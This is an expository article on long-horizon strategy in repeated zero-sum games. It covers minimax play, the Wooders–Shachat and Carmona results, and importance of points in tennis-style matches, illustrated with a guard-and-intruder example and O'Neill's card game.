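# Long-horizon strategies in repeated zero-sum games and iterated adversarial testing

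## What repeated strictly competitive games are

In a repeated strictly competitive game, two players meet many times, and each can review the earlier rounds before acting in the next. Whatever is good for one player is bad for the other, so they have nothing to bargain over. Game theorists call this pure conflict. The points of a tennis match have roughly this form, as do the hands of a two-player poker game.

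Suppose a guard and an intruder meet on a hundred nights. Each night the intruder tries one of two doors while the guard watches one of them. In the morning both know which door he tried, which door she watched and whether he got in. Should either of them plan beyond the current night? The intruder might spend a week at the back door to draw the guard there, then switch to the front. The guard might accept a few losses to learn his habits. But such plans may gain nothing, and each player may do as well by treating every night as the only one. In this example, the intruder is the adversary, whose forward planning is in question, and the guard is the defender, who faces it.

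### One night

The game the guard and the intruder play on a single night is the stage game. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs for each pair of actions. Suppose the guard always stops the intruder if she is at the right door. If she is at the wrong one, the front lock fails nine times in ten and the better back lock fails six times in ten. The table gives the intruder's chance of getting in.

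| | Guard watches front | Guard watches back |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder tries front | 0 | 0.9 |
| Intruder tries back | 0.6 | 0 |

Each night he either gets in or does not. A stage game like this, with no draws or degrees of winning, is a two-outcome game.

Either player does worse by being predictable. A guard who always watched the front would lose 60 per cent of the time to an intruder who noticed, and one who always watched the back would lose 90 per cent. Each therefore does better with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to every action, than with a pure strategy, which puts all the probability on one. To find the guard's best mixture, let q be the probability that she watches the front. The intruder gets in with chance 0.9 × (1 − q) at the front and 0.6 × q at the back. If one of these were larger, he would go to that door, and she could lower his chance by watching it more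 often. At her best mixture the two are equal, so q = 0.6, and he gets in with chance 0.36 whichever door he tries. The same reasoning for the intruder, with p as the probability that he tries the front, gives 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.9 × p, so p = 0.4. He tries the back more often, even though it has the better lock, because the guard is more often at the front.

Karlin and Peres (2015) call this method equalizing payoffs in *Game Theory, Alive*. It works when both players have to randomise. Some games instead have a saddle point, a pair of pure actions from which neither player would want to switch, so one should check for that first.

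The value of the stage game is 0.36, which is the chance of winning, or more generally the expected payoff, that each side can enforce. A minimax strategy secures this value whatever the opponent does. The guard's minimax strategy is to cover the front with probability 60 per cent and the back with probability 40 per cent.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions has a value. A zero-sum game is one in which the two payoffs always add up to zero, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. If x stands for the first player's mixed strategy, y for the second's, and E(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff, then there is a number V such that

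max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = V = min over y of max over x of E(x, y).

Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, interprets the two sides of the minimax equation as differing in who commits first. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second chooses the best reply to it; on the right, the second player commits first. With pure strategies, the order usually matters a great deal. An intruder who had to announce his door would never get in, while a guard who had to announce hers could reduce his chance of getting in only to 0.6. When both can randomise, his chance is 0.36 whichever of them commits first. The guard could then announce her 60–40 rule without losing anything, provided that the intruder does not learn which door she will guard tonight.

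The theorem covers any finite number of actions, so it applies to a guard with two doors or two thousand, but games with infinitely many actions need some further condition. Holzman's standard counterexample is the larger number game, in which each player names a positive whole number and the larger one wins. Against any mixed strategy, the opponent can name a number large enough to bring the player's chance of winning as close to zero as the opponent likes. The two sides of the equation are then 0 and 1, and the game has no value. Holzman gives a sufficient condition for win-or-lose games with countably many actions. It extends one player's list of strategies to include every strategy that an existing one weakly dominates, meaning that the existing one wins against everything the new one beats. The game has a value if, for every infinite sequence of strategies on the extended list in which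 each dominates the one before, some single strategy dominates them all. The larger number game fails this condition because no strategy dominates all of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Holzman also proves that a win-or-lose game keeps a value under every deletion of actions exactly when no part of it reproduces the larger number game.

### Opposed interests and zero sums

A strictly competitive game is a two-player game in which the players have opposite preferences over the outcomes. Their payoffs need not add up to zero, and those of real opponents rarely do. A break-in may lead to a guard losing her job and the intruder gaining a bicycle. Her loss and his gain are unequal, but she still prefers that the break-in fail and he prefers that it succeed.

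Comparing the two notions requires a scale for preferences, which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied in 1944. Under their theorem, as presented in *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015), a person whose ranking of gambles meets certain consistency axioms ranks them as if by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and preferring the gamble with the higher average utility. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.

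Robert Aumann claimed without proof in 1987 that strictly competitive games are zero-sum under a suitable choice of utilities. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved this for finite games in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009). They call a game strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. In any such game, the second player's payoff is a constant minus a positive multiple of the first player's. For example, if an intruder's payoff is 1 for getting in and 0 otherwise, the guard's might be −150 for a break-in and 50 for a quiet night, which is 50 minus 200 times the intruder's payoff. Rescaling the guard's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing any of her choices. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* describes this geometrically, with outcomes plotted by their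 worth to each player falling on a line of negative slope.

In one of their two proofs, Adler and colleagues reverse the sign of the second player's payoffs and rescale both tables to run from 0 to 1. Because the players' interests are opposed, both tables have their 0s and 1s in the same cells. Suppose the tables differ elsewhere, and consider the cell where the gap between them is largest. By randomising between a 0 cell and a 1 cell, the players can produce a mixture worth exactly as much as that cell in the first table, and strict competition means the two must also be equal in the second. The average gap over the mixture would then have to equal the largest gap. But the mixture gives some weight to a cell with no gap, so its average gap must be smaller. This is a contradiction, so the tables agree everywhere.

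It matters that the definition covers mixed strategies, because players who rank outcomes in opposite order can still prefer the same gamble. Suppose the intruder can also steal part of the loot. He values stealing everything at 1, part at 0.2 and nothing at 0, while the guard values the same outcomes at 0, 0.2 and 1. Their rankings are exactly reversed, but a coin toss between everything and nothing is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to the partial theft. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) warn of this possibility in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, which extends the 2009 theorem beyond finite games. It cannot arise with only two outcomes, because each player then simply wants a higher chance of the outcome he or she prefers.

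### A hundred nights

A repeated game is a sequence of stage games in which the players see the record of past rounds, called the history, and may base their choices on it. One night of the guard's game has six possible outcomes: both players at the front, both at the back, and two ways for them to miss each other, each of which may or may not end in a successful entry. There are thus 6 possible histories before the second night, 36 before the third, and 6⁹⁹, or about 10⁷⁷, before the hundredth.

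Conitzer and Sandholm's *BL-WoLF* defines a strategy in the repeated game as one that prescribes a stage-game strategy for every possible history. The set of such strategies is enormous, and nearly all of them are uninteresting. The simplest is stage-wise minimax play, in which a player uses a minimax strategy of the current stage game in every round and ignores past and future. If both players do this, the intruder can expect 36 entries in a hundred nights, with a standard deviation of about 5. A long-horizon strategy, such as the week at the back door, gives up something in one round, or conditions on history, for the sake of later rounds.

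Conitzer and Sandholm value the whole sequence by adding up the payoffs of the rounds. A player may also care about how much the total could vary, which depends on risk attitude, the way a player ranks gambles with equal expected payoff. Following Bonanno, a risk-averse person prefers the expected value of a gamble for certain to the gamble itself, a risk-loving person prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. For example, an intruder might choose between exactly 36 entries and a gamble with the same expected value, which gives him 100 entries with probability 0.36 and otherwise none. Each risk attitude corresponds to a different shape of the utility curve.

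| Utility of n entries | 36 for certain | The gamble | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n (concave) | 6 | 3.6 | risk averse |
| n (straight) | 36 | 36 | risk neutral |
| n² (convex) | 1,296 | 3,600 | risk loving |

On the concave curve, each further entry adds less than the one before, so the chance of getting a hundred does not make up for the chance of getting none, while on the convex curve each further entry adds more. Bonanno treats both attitudes to risk as matters of taste that rationality does not settle.

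Repetition can therefore give the players a common interest that they cannot have in a single night. Suppose the intruder's utility is √n, where n is the number of nights he gets in, and the guard's is the square root of the number of nights she keeps him out. The certain 36 entries are worth 6 to him and 8 to her, while the gamble is worth only 3.6 and 6.4, so both prefer certainty. The repeated game is thus not strictly competitive, even though every stage game is. It is far from obvious that players who care about the spread of the total should treat each night separately, because they can change that spread by reacting to earlier nights.

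### Guarantees and best responses

It is easy to confuse the strategy that secures the most against any opponent with the one that does best against a particular opponent. Suppose the guard tosses a fair coin each night to choose a door. The intruder then gets in with probability 0.45 at the front and 0.30 at the back, so his best response is to try the front door every night, for an expected 45 entries in a hundred nights. His minimax strategy yields an expected 36, nine fewer, but it guarantees that expectation whatever the guard does. The best response is riskier, because if the guard notices the pattern and stays at the front, the intruder won't get in again while he keeps trying that door.

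A minimax strategy can profit from some of an opponent's errors. In a game that Karlin and Peres call Plus One, each player writes down a whole number. If the numbers differ by one, the player with the higher number wins a dollar; if they differ by more, that player pays two dollars. The value of the game is zero, and the optimal strategy is to write 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An opponent who writes 4 against this strategy loses 1.25 dollars on average. In the guard's game, the coin-tossing guard does no worse against the intruder's minimax strategy than if she played optimally, so he has to leave that strategy to profit from her error.

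A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a finite zero-sum game, these pairs are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies. If the guard plays 60–40, the intruder cannot get in more than 36 per cent of the time, whichever door or mixture of doors he chooses.

### The two views

On one view, neither opponent can do better than to play each round as if it were the only one. Wooders and Shachat (2001), in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, proved a result of this kind for sequences of strictly competitive two-outcome games, whatever the players' risk attitudes. They assume a form of preference monotonicity, meaning that a player prefers winning a round to losing it when all other rounds are held fixed. Walker, Wooders and Amir (2010), in *Equilibrium play in matches*, reached a similar conclusion for contests such as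 tennis, in which points decide a match. On this view, the intruder's week at the back door is wasted effort against a competent guard, who can stay safe without studying the intruder's habits.

On the other view, an adversary gains by planning across rounds. Its proponents accept the theorems but doubt that real contests meet their conditions. Conitzer and Sandholm, for instance, study an opponent who knows the game and exploits a learner who does not. Karlin and Peres recall that the Allies in the Second World War, having broken the German Enigma code, had reason not to act on some of what they read, even when it would have helped in that day's fighting, because the Germans might then have changed the code.

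The disagreement depends on five assumptions, and each can fail for the guard and the intruder. A night may have more than two outcomes, for example if the intruder can take part of the loot. Winning early might hurt him later by bringing in the police and spoiling a larger theft. He may know something the guard does not, such as which lock is faulty. His tools may wear out, or her overtime budget may run out, so that what either uses tonight is unavailable tomorrow. And the guard may not play minimax, but instead go each night to the door he tried the night before.

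## Why playing each round on its own can be enough

Suppose first that both players are risk neutral. If the guard plays her 60–40 strategy independently every night, the intruder's chance of getting in is 0.36 each night, whatever happened earlier. The expected total is the sum of these chances, so he can expect 36 entries over 100 nights under any plan. His own minimax strategy guarantees him the same expected total against any plan of hers. The value of the repeated game is therefore a hundred times the value of the stage game, and both players can guarantee it by playing their minimax strategies each night.

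The intruder gains nothing against this guard by spending the week at the back door. He expects 7 × 0.36 = 2.52 entries that week, as in any other, and when he switches to the front his chance is still 0.36. The ruse works only if his record influences her. If a week at the back led her to watch the back with probability 0.8, his chance at the front would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

This argument holds only if the players are risk-neutral. It holds even if the rounds depend on one another, because the expectation of the sum is still the sum of the expectations. It also holds if a round has more than two outcomes, or if the stage game changes from night to night. For example, if the locks changed so that the values on three nights were 0.36, 0.2 and 0.5, the value of the three nights together would be 1.06.

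### O'Neill's card game

A simple card game shows what attitudes to risk could change. *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987) introduced it for experiments. Each player holds a joker and three number cards (an ace, a two and a three), and both lay down one card at the same time. Player A wins if both lay jokers or if they lay different number cards. Player B wins if they lay the same number card or if only one of them lays a joker. The table shows the winner for each pair of cards.

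| | B: joker | B: ace | B: two | B: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joker | A | B | B | B |
| A: ace | B | B | A | A |
| A: two | B | A | B | A |
| A: three | B | A | A | B |

The number cards are interchangeable, so B can give them equal probabilities. If B lays the joker with probability j, A's joker wins with probability j, and each of A's number cards wins with probability 2(1 − j)/3. These probabilities are equal when j = 0.4. The same calculation for A also gives 0.4, so each player should lay the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. A then wins 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. O'Neill's subjects came close to these frequencies on average, though individuals varied a good deal.

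O'Neill wanted a game whose solution did not depend on how much the subjects valued different sums of money. A single round has this property, because a player either wins the prize or does not, and anyone who wants the prize will want the highest chance of winning it. Over a whole session, however, these preferences could matter. In the experiment in *Minimax Play by Teams* (Okano 2008), subjects played 150 rounds for 50 yen a win, so they could win anything from nothing to 7,500 yen. One person might prefer a steady income and another a gamble, and each might try to adjust their play accordingly.

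### The theorem of Wooders and Shachat

Wooders and Shachat showed that such adjustments do not occur in equilibrium. Their theorem covers any finite sequence of strictly competitive games with two outcomes each, even if the games differ. If preferences satisfy monotonicity, then in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, the players play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at each stage.

Preference monotonicity requires only that, when two records differ in a single round, the player prefers the one with the win in that round. A player may still value the first win more than the tenth, hate losing streaks, or care more about the final round than about all the others together. The condition does not determine how a player ranks a win followed by two losses against a loss followed by two wins.

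The result is surprising because players with curved utilities can have interests in common, as the guard and the intruder did over a hundred nights. Suppose that A and B play O'Neill's game twice, and that each player's utility is the square root of their number of wins, so 0, 1 and 2 wins are worth 0, 1 and 1.41. Under stage-wise minimax play, A wins neither round with probability 0.36, one with probability 0.48 and both with probability 0.16, which gives A an expected utility of 0.71. The same calculation gives B 0.99. If each won one round instead, both would have a utility of 1. They could do this by both playing jokers in the first round, so that A wins, and then having A play a joker against B's ace in the second, so that B wins.

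A would break this bargain in the second round. If A expects B to lay the ace, A can lay a two instead and finish with two wins, worth 1.41, and B has no third round in which to retaliate. B can foresee this, so B has no reason to give away the first round in return for the second.

### What a player can guarantee

Playing minimax in each round also protects a player who cares about the whole record. We can compare A with an imaginary gambler who wins each round independently with probability 0.4. One random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides each round for both. The gambler wins if the number is below 0.4, and A wins if it is below A's chance of winning that round, given everything that has happened so far. This procedure reproduces A's real chances. If A plays minimax, A's chance is never below 0.4, so A wins every round that the gambler wins.

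A's record is therefore either the same as the gambler's or the same with some losses turned into wins. Under preference monotonicity, each such change makes the record better for A. A therefore does at least as well as the gambler for every sequence of random numbers, and so also on average, whatever the shape of A's utility curve. Probability theorists call this method "coupling" because it ties two random processes to the same draws. It also works if the stage games have different values, provided the gambler's chance of winning changes each round to match.

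In O'Neill's game, A's minimax strategy wins with probability exactly 0.4 against every card, so B cannot influence even the spread of A's results, by reacting to earlier rounds or otherwise. In other games, an opponent can choose a move that leaves him worse off than the value of the game. Suppose the building also has a skylight, through which the intruder gets in one time in ten if the guard is elsewhere and never if she is watching it. A guard who plays 60–40 between the doors keeps him out with probability 0.64 at either door and 0.9 at the skylight. On a skylight night, a draw of 0.7 would be a success for the guard because it is below 0.9, but a failure for the gambler because it is above 0.64.

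The same coupling works in the other direction. If B plays minimax, A's chance of winning is never above 0.4, so the gambler wins every round that A wins. A therefore can't get more expected utility than the gambler, whatever plan A follows. This means stage-wise minimax play gives A the best guarantee available in the repeated game. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another plan, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium for any risk attitudes. Showing that no other kind of play can occur in equilibrium takes a further argument.

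### Working backwards from the last round

That argument is backward induction, which solves the last round first and then uses the answer to solve the round before it. Suppose A has the square-root utilities in two rounds of O'Neill's game. Winning the second round would raise A's utility from 1 to 1.41 if A won the first, and from 0 to 1 if A lost it. A gains more from winning after a loss, but in both cases A wants to win, and B, whose utility rises with B's own wins, wants A to lose. The second round's only equilibrium is therefore the usual one, in which A wins with probability 0.4.

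A player's continuation value at any point is what the rest of the game is worth to them. After a win in the first round, A's continuation value is 0.4 × 1.41 + 0.6 × 1, or about 1.17. After a loss, it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40. The table adds a risk-neutral player and a risk-loving one.

| A's utility for 0, 1 and 2 wins | After a win | After a loss | Before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1.41 (risk averse) | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
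| 0, 1, 2 (risk neutral) | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 4 (risk loving) | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

So in the first round, the risk-averse player is playing for 1.17 against 0.40, and the risk-loving player for 2.20 against 0.40. These are the payoffs of the original card game on a different scale. Lasso de la Vega and Volij (2016) recall in *The value of a draw in quasi-binary matches* that multiplying every payoff in a zero-sum game by a positive number and adding a constant changes the value in the same way but doesn't change the optimal strategies. For the risk-averse player, the value of the first round is 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.77, which is the 0.71 in the last column.

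The same argument works for any number of rounds. Suppose both players will play stage-game equilibria in all later rounds. A's chances in those rounds are then the same whether A wins or loses now. Whatever happens in those rounds, A prefers the record that includes a win now, so A's continuation value is higher after a win than after a loss. The opposite holds for B. The current round is therefore again a contest in which A wants to win and B wants A to lose, and its equilibria are those of the stage game.

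*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a well-known theorem of this kind for ordinary repeated games: if the stage game has a single Nash equilibrium, repeating that equilibrium is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies are still in equilibrium after every possible history, including histories they would never produce. The usual proof adds up the payoffs of the rounds, so earlier results are a constant that cannot affect later choices. With curved utilities, earlier results matter because they change how much is at stake. But with only two outcomes, a change in the stakes cannot change how anyone should play, as long as winning remains better than losing.

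### Histories that never occur

Wooders and Shachat's theorem applies to all Nash equilibria, including those that are not subgame perfect. A Nash equilibrium requires sensible play only after histories that occur with positive probability, so a player might threaten to do something foolish if the opponent departs from the expected path. In many repeated games, such threats can support behaviour that would otherwise make no sense.

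Threats of future punishment fail here because each player can fall back on minimax play. Suppose the players are expected to play a stage-game equilibrium in every round after the current one. A player who deviates now can play minimax in the remaining rounds and, by the coupling argument, do at least as well in them as if they had not deviated. The threat therefore can't leave them worse off in those rounds, so each player chooses whatever gives the best chance of winning the current round. Applying this argument backwards from the last round proves the theorem.

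The theorem does not determine what players would do after histories that never occur. In the game with the skylight, the intruder never tries the skylight in equilibrium, because it gives him a 0.1 chance of getting in and the doors give him 0.36. Suppose the two play for two nights. The guard plans to play 60–40 on both, except that if he tries the skylight on the first night, she will toss a fair coin to choose which door to watch on the second. The coin toss is a mistake, because he could then get in at the front with probability 0.45. But to exploit it he would have to try the skylight first, for a total of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 expected entries, which is less than the 0.72 he gets by using the doors on both nights. He therefore never triggers the mistake, and her plan is part of a Nash equilibrium. It would not be if she planned to watch the back for certain after a skylight night, because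 he could then expect 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 entry by trying the skylight first.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each gain by blaming the other, whatever the other does. Against an opponent who always blames, one best response is to blame until the opponent has stayed silent ten times, then stay silent for good. The plan to stay silent doesn't lower the player's payoff because this opponent never stays silent, so the player never switches.

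Subgame perfection rules out both the coin toss and the silence. O'Neill's game doesn't require this refinement, because the minimax strategy gives every card a positive probability, so every history can occur. Okano can therefore state that the repeated game, like the stage game, has a unique equilibrium.

### A player who wants exactly one win

The theorem fails if a player sometimes prefers to lose. Suppose A plays O'Neill's game twice and wants to win exactly once, perhaps because a second win would make B suspect cheating. A's utilities for 0, 1 and 2 wins are 0, 1 and 0, while B wants as many wins as possible. If A wins the first round, both players want B to win the second. A can then play a joker and B an ace, and neither has any reason to change cards. This is an equilibrium in the second round of the repeated game, but not in the stage game, where A would switch to a two.

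Both players gain from this. After a win, A is now certain to get the result it wants, and after a loss, A still has a 0.4 chance of it. Both players therefore want to win the first round, and they play it in the usual way. A ends up with exactly one win with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, compared with 0.48 under stage-wise minimax play. B's expected number of wins rises from 1.2 to 1.36.

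A cannot bring this about alone. If B keeps to the minimax strategy in the second round, A wins with probability 0.4 whichever card A plays, even when trying to lose. Both players using minimax in each round is therefore still an equilibrium in this example, but there is now a second equilibrium that both players prefer.

A milder failure occurs when a win sometimes makes no difference. Suppose A needs at least one win in two rounds, so that zero, one and two wins have utilities of 0, 1 and 1. The coupling argument still holds, since an extra win never lowers A's utility, and A can still guarantee a 0.64 chance of success. But if A wins the first round, the second cannot change A's utility, so equilibrium allows A to play any card in it. Contests with a single prize at the end often contain such rounds, which is why Walker and colleagues use a different condition for them. Their condition,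 match monotonicity, requires that winning the current point always raises the chance of winning the match.

### More than two players

Wooders and Shachat also prove a result of this kind for more than two players, but it concerns subgame-perfect equilibria. An example shows why Nash equilibrium would be too weak. Suppose an intruder faces two guards, each of whom can earn a nightly bonus. If he chooses to be bold, he gets in with probability 0.5 and each guard earns her bonus with probability 0.5. If he chooses to be cautious, he gets in with probability 0.2 and each guard earns her bonus with probability 0.9. Either guard can call for a lockdown, which forfeits her bonus for the night. If both do, the intruder cannot get in. If only one does, it has no effect on him or on the other guard.

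Everyone either wins or loses each night, as the theorem requires. On a single night, neither guard would call for a lockdown, so the intruder would be bold. Over two nights, however, the guards might threaten to lock the building on the second night if he is bold on the first. Being cautious and then bold gives him 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 expected entries, while being bold and then facing the lockdown gives him 0.5. He is therefore cautious on the first night, and the guards never have to carry out the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium, but its first-night play is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

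It is not subgame perfect, because if he were bold, each guard would do better to leave the lockdown to the other and keep her chance of a bonus. A threat like this works by hurting both the person who makes it and the person who receives it. When two players have strictly opposed interests, no action in a round can hurt both, but three players cannot all have interests opposed in this way.

### Rounds without end

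Backward induction needs a last round to start from, but *Equilibrium Outcomes of Repeated Two-Person, Zero-Sum Games* (Carmona, 2003) considers a finite zero-sum game that two players repeat forever. It also lets the players' preferences change over time. A player with time-inconsistent preferences may make a plan and later want to abandon it without having learned anything new. For example, an intruder who always gives the current night double weight values Thursday and Friday equally on Monday, but on Thursday he values Thursday twice as much as Friday.

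Carmona gives each player a separate payoff function for every period, and assumes that each function is strictly increasing in the payoff of every stage and that the two players' functions add up to zero in every period. Under these assumptions, a sequence of play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when every round is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Carmona describes this result as part of the oral tradition of game theory for players who maximise a discounted sum, in which each round counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before.

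The proof compares guaranteed payoffs instead of using backward induction. In any period, each player can choose the best reply to the opponent's current strategy and then secure at least the stage-game value in every later round. The equilibrium must be worth at least as much to each player as this deviation, and the deviation is worth at least as much as receiving the value in every round from now on. The two players' payoffs from receiving the value every round sum to zero, and so do their equilibrium payoffs. If one player got more than this, the other would get less, so both get exactly this amount. A best reply to the opponent's current strategy therefore can't earn more than the value, which means that each player's current strategy is minimax.

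The zero-sum assumption is strong. If the intruder counts tonight double, the guard must too, and two players who both dislike risk will usually violate it. Carmona also assumes that players observe each other's mixed strategies and evaluate the expected payoff of each round. The theorem therefore does not cover players who dislike spread in the number of actual wins, the feature that makes Wooders and Shachat's result surprising. It does allow any number of outcomes in a round. For two-outcome games with a last round, backward induction handles changing preferences without the zero-sum assumption, provided that on each night the player would rather win that night than lose it.

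Carmona gives an example to show that something like the zero-sum assumption is necessary. The stage game is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Both players value a sequence of results by its discounted sum, plus a large bonus if the sequence is exactly loss, win, loss, win and so on. The example does not work as stated because it violates the assumption that payoffs are strictly increasing. A player who also won the first round would lose the bonus, so an extra win could make the player worse off.

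A different bonus repairs it. Suppose each player receives a large bonus for never losing two rounds in a row, so winning an extra round can't forfeit it. The players can agree to take turns winning, and to toss fair coins forever if either of them breaks the agreement. After that, each player is certain to lose twice in a row eventually. If the bonus is worth more than all the extra wins a player could hope for, neither will break the agreement. Tossing coins is itself an equilibrium, so the threat is credible. Preference monotonicity holds and every round has two outcomes, yet no round on the agreed path is an equilibrium of the stage game. With a fixed last round, the agreement would collapse, because the player due to lose that round could win it instead and still collect the bonus.

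## Matches in which the score carries over

In the 2019 Wimbledon men's final, Roger Federer won 218 points and Novak Djokovic 204, but Djokovic won the title. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) traces this to the scoring system, in which each game starts from zero and the points a player wins in a lost game count for nothing. A tennis player wants points only for their effect on the score. Wooders and Shachat's theorem does not apply to such a contest because it assumes that one more win always improves a record, whereas several more points for Federer might not have changed the result.

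Some points also matter far more than others. Walker, Wooders and Amir found a condition under which it is still a mistake to play the important points differently, for example by saving the best serve for them.

### States and point games

Walker and colleagues call a contest of this kind a binary Markov game, or a match. In each state of the match, the players play a point game, which has two possible outcomes. The winner of the point determines which of two states comes next. The match ends when it reaches a state in which one player has won it. The players may base their choices on everything that has happened so far, but only the current state affects what can happen next.

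In tennis, the state consists of the score, the server and the side of the court the serve comes from. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, assume that a match contains only four different point games, two for each server, because a player may serve better from one side than from the other. In their model, the server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver guesses which. Their example below uses made-up numbers that resemble real ones. Each entry is the server's chance of winning the point, counting wins that come after a rally or second serve.

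| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve to the right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If we equalize payoffs as in the guard's game, the server goes left with probability 8/15 (about 0.53) and the receiver expects left with probability 2/3. The value of the point game is 0.65.

### The importance of a point

Let v(s) be player A's chance of winning the match from state s if both players use minimax strategies at every point. Call the two successor states s⁺, which follows if A wins the point, and s⁻, which follows if A loses it. If A wins the current point with probability π, A's chance of winning the match is

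π × v(s⁺) + (1 − π) × v(s⁻) = v(s⁻) + π × [v(s⁺) − v(s⁻)].

Sports statisticians call the difference in square brackets the importance of the point. The players' actions at this point affect only π, so to express the point game's table in terms of the match, we multiply each entry by the importance and add a constant. If the importance is positive, this only changes the scale, as in the two-round card game, and the players should mix as they would if the point were the whole contest.

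Suppose the two players above play the best of three points, with A serving throughout. We calculate the table backwards from 1–1, where A wins the match with probability 0.65.

| Score (A first) | A's chance of winning the match | If A wins the point | If A loses it | Importance | Probability that A serves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.718 | 0.878 | 0.423 | 0.455 | 0.53 |
| 1–0 | 0.878 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
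| 0–1 | 0.423 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 1–1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

At 1–0, for example, the top row of the serving table becomes 0.853 and 0.927, and the bottom row 0.906 and 0.822. At 0–1, the top row is 0.377 and 0.514, and the bottom row 0.475 and 0.319. Despite these differences, the probability of choosing the top row that equalizes the two columns is still 8/15 at both scores.

The differences in importance can be much larger in a real tennis game, which a player wins by taking at least four points and leading by at least two. If the server wins each point with probability 0.65, the point's importance for winning the game is 0.03 when the server leads 40–0 and 0.78 when the server trails 30–40. The point at 30–40 matters about 28 times as much, but if the point game is the same at both scores, the optimal mix is too. A serve with a better chance of winning the point at 30–40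 would also have a better chance at 40–0. Saving it for more important points would make sense only if using it now made it less effective later, which cannot happen in this model.

### Three results

The argument requires every point to have positive importance, meaning that v(s⁺) is greater than v(s⁻) in every state. This condition is called match monotonicity. Walker and colleagues prove that, under this condition, if both players play an equilibrium of the point game at every point, they are playing a Nash equilibrium of the match. They also prove that a player who plays minimax at every point is playing minimax in the match, so a more elaborate strategy can't offer a better guarantee. If every point game has a unique equilibrium, the only equilibrium of the match is minimax play at every point.

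The guarantee holds even if there is no last point from which to reason backwards. Suppose A plays minimax at every point while B follows any plan. A then wins each point with at least the probability used to calculate v. Because winning a point is better for A than losing it, the average of v after each point is at least as high as v before it, so B cannot push the average down. When the match is over, v is 1 if A has won and 0 if A has lost, so its average is A's chance of winning. If the match is certain to end, A therefore wins the best-of-three match with probability at least 0.718. The same reasoning for B shows that A cannot do better than 0.718 against minimax play, so neither player can gain by abandoning it.

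The third result follows much as in Carmona's proof for endless games. If A used any other mixture at a point that the players might reach, B could exploit it there and then play minimax for the rest of the match, which would give B a better chance than the value allows.

Walker and Wooders found that Martina Navratilova had expressed the theorem's idea in her own words. The night before the 1990 Wimbledon final, she summed up her strategy as "Think about that point and that point only."

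### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The guard and the intruder could have a common interest over a hundred nights because both disliked uncertainty about the number of entries. Suppose instead that the intruder wins a single prize if he gets in on at least 40 of the nights, and the guard wins it otherwise. Under minimax play, his chance of winning is a little under a quarter. The whole contest now has only two outcomes, so attitudes to risk make no difference, as in a single round of O'Neill's game. He wants to maximize his chance of the prize and she wants to minimize it, with no certain compromise that both would prefer.

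In a two-outcome game, a player who is behind cannot follow the common advice to take more risks, because an action affects only the chance of winning the point. An intruder with 5 entries after 50 nights, for example, has no riskier door to try. A losing football team can send its goalkeeper forward, which makes a goal more likely at both ends. This is possible only because a minute of football can also pass without a goal.

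The contest must stop once one side has won, because any nights after the intruder's fortieth entry would have an importance of zero.

### Which scoring rules satisfy the condition

In a best-of-three match with A serving throughout, the opening point changes the result only if A wins exactly one of the other two points. Its importance is therefore the probability that those two are split, which is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. In a best-of-any-odd-number match, the importance of a point is likewise the probability that the other points are split evenly, as long as earlier results do not change the later point games. Importance is therefore never negative, and it is positive if both players have some chance of winning every point.

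Tennis has this kind of contest at three levels. Winning a point improves a player's chance of winning the game, winning the game improves the chance of winning the set, and winning the set improves the chance of winning the match. The importance of a point for the match is the product of these three effects. For example, if the effects are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, winning the point adds 0.06 to the chance of winning the match. Tennis is the main application of Walker and colleagues' theorem.

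When the result of one point decides who serves next, a player might deliberately lose a point to get a better position for the next one. Stromquist et al. (2018) compared four serving rules for sports like volleyball, badminton and squash. Under the standard rule, the winner of a point serves the next one. The catch-up rule gives the serve to the loser, and two trailing rules give it to whoever is behind in the total score. They found that deliberately losing a point can help under one of the trailing rules but never under the other three.

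Suppose two players play the best of three points, the server wins each point with probability 0.8, and A serves first. Under the trailing rule in this example, the player who has just drawn level serves at 1–1.

| Who serves next | A's chance after winning the first point | A's chance after losing it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the last point | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Loser of the last point | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
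| Player who trails, or who has just drawn level | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |

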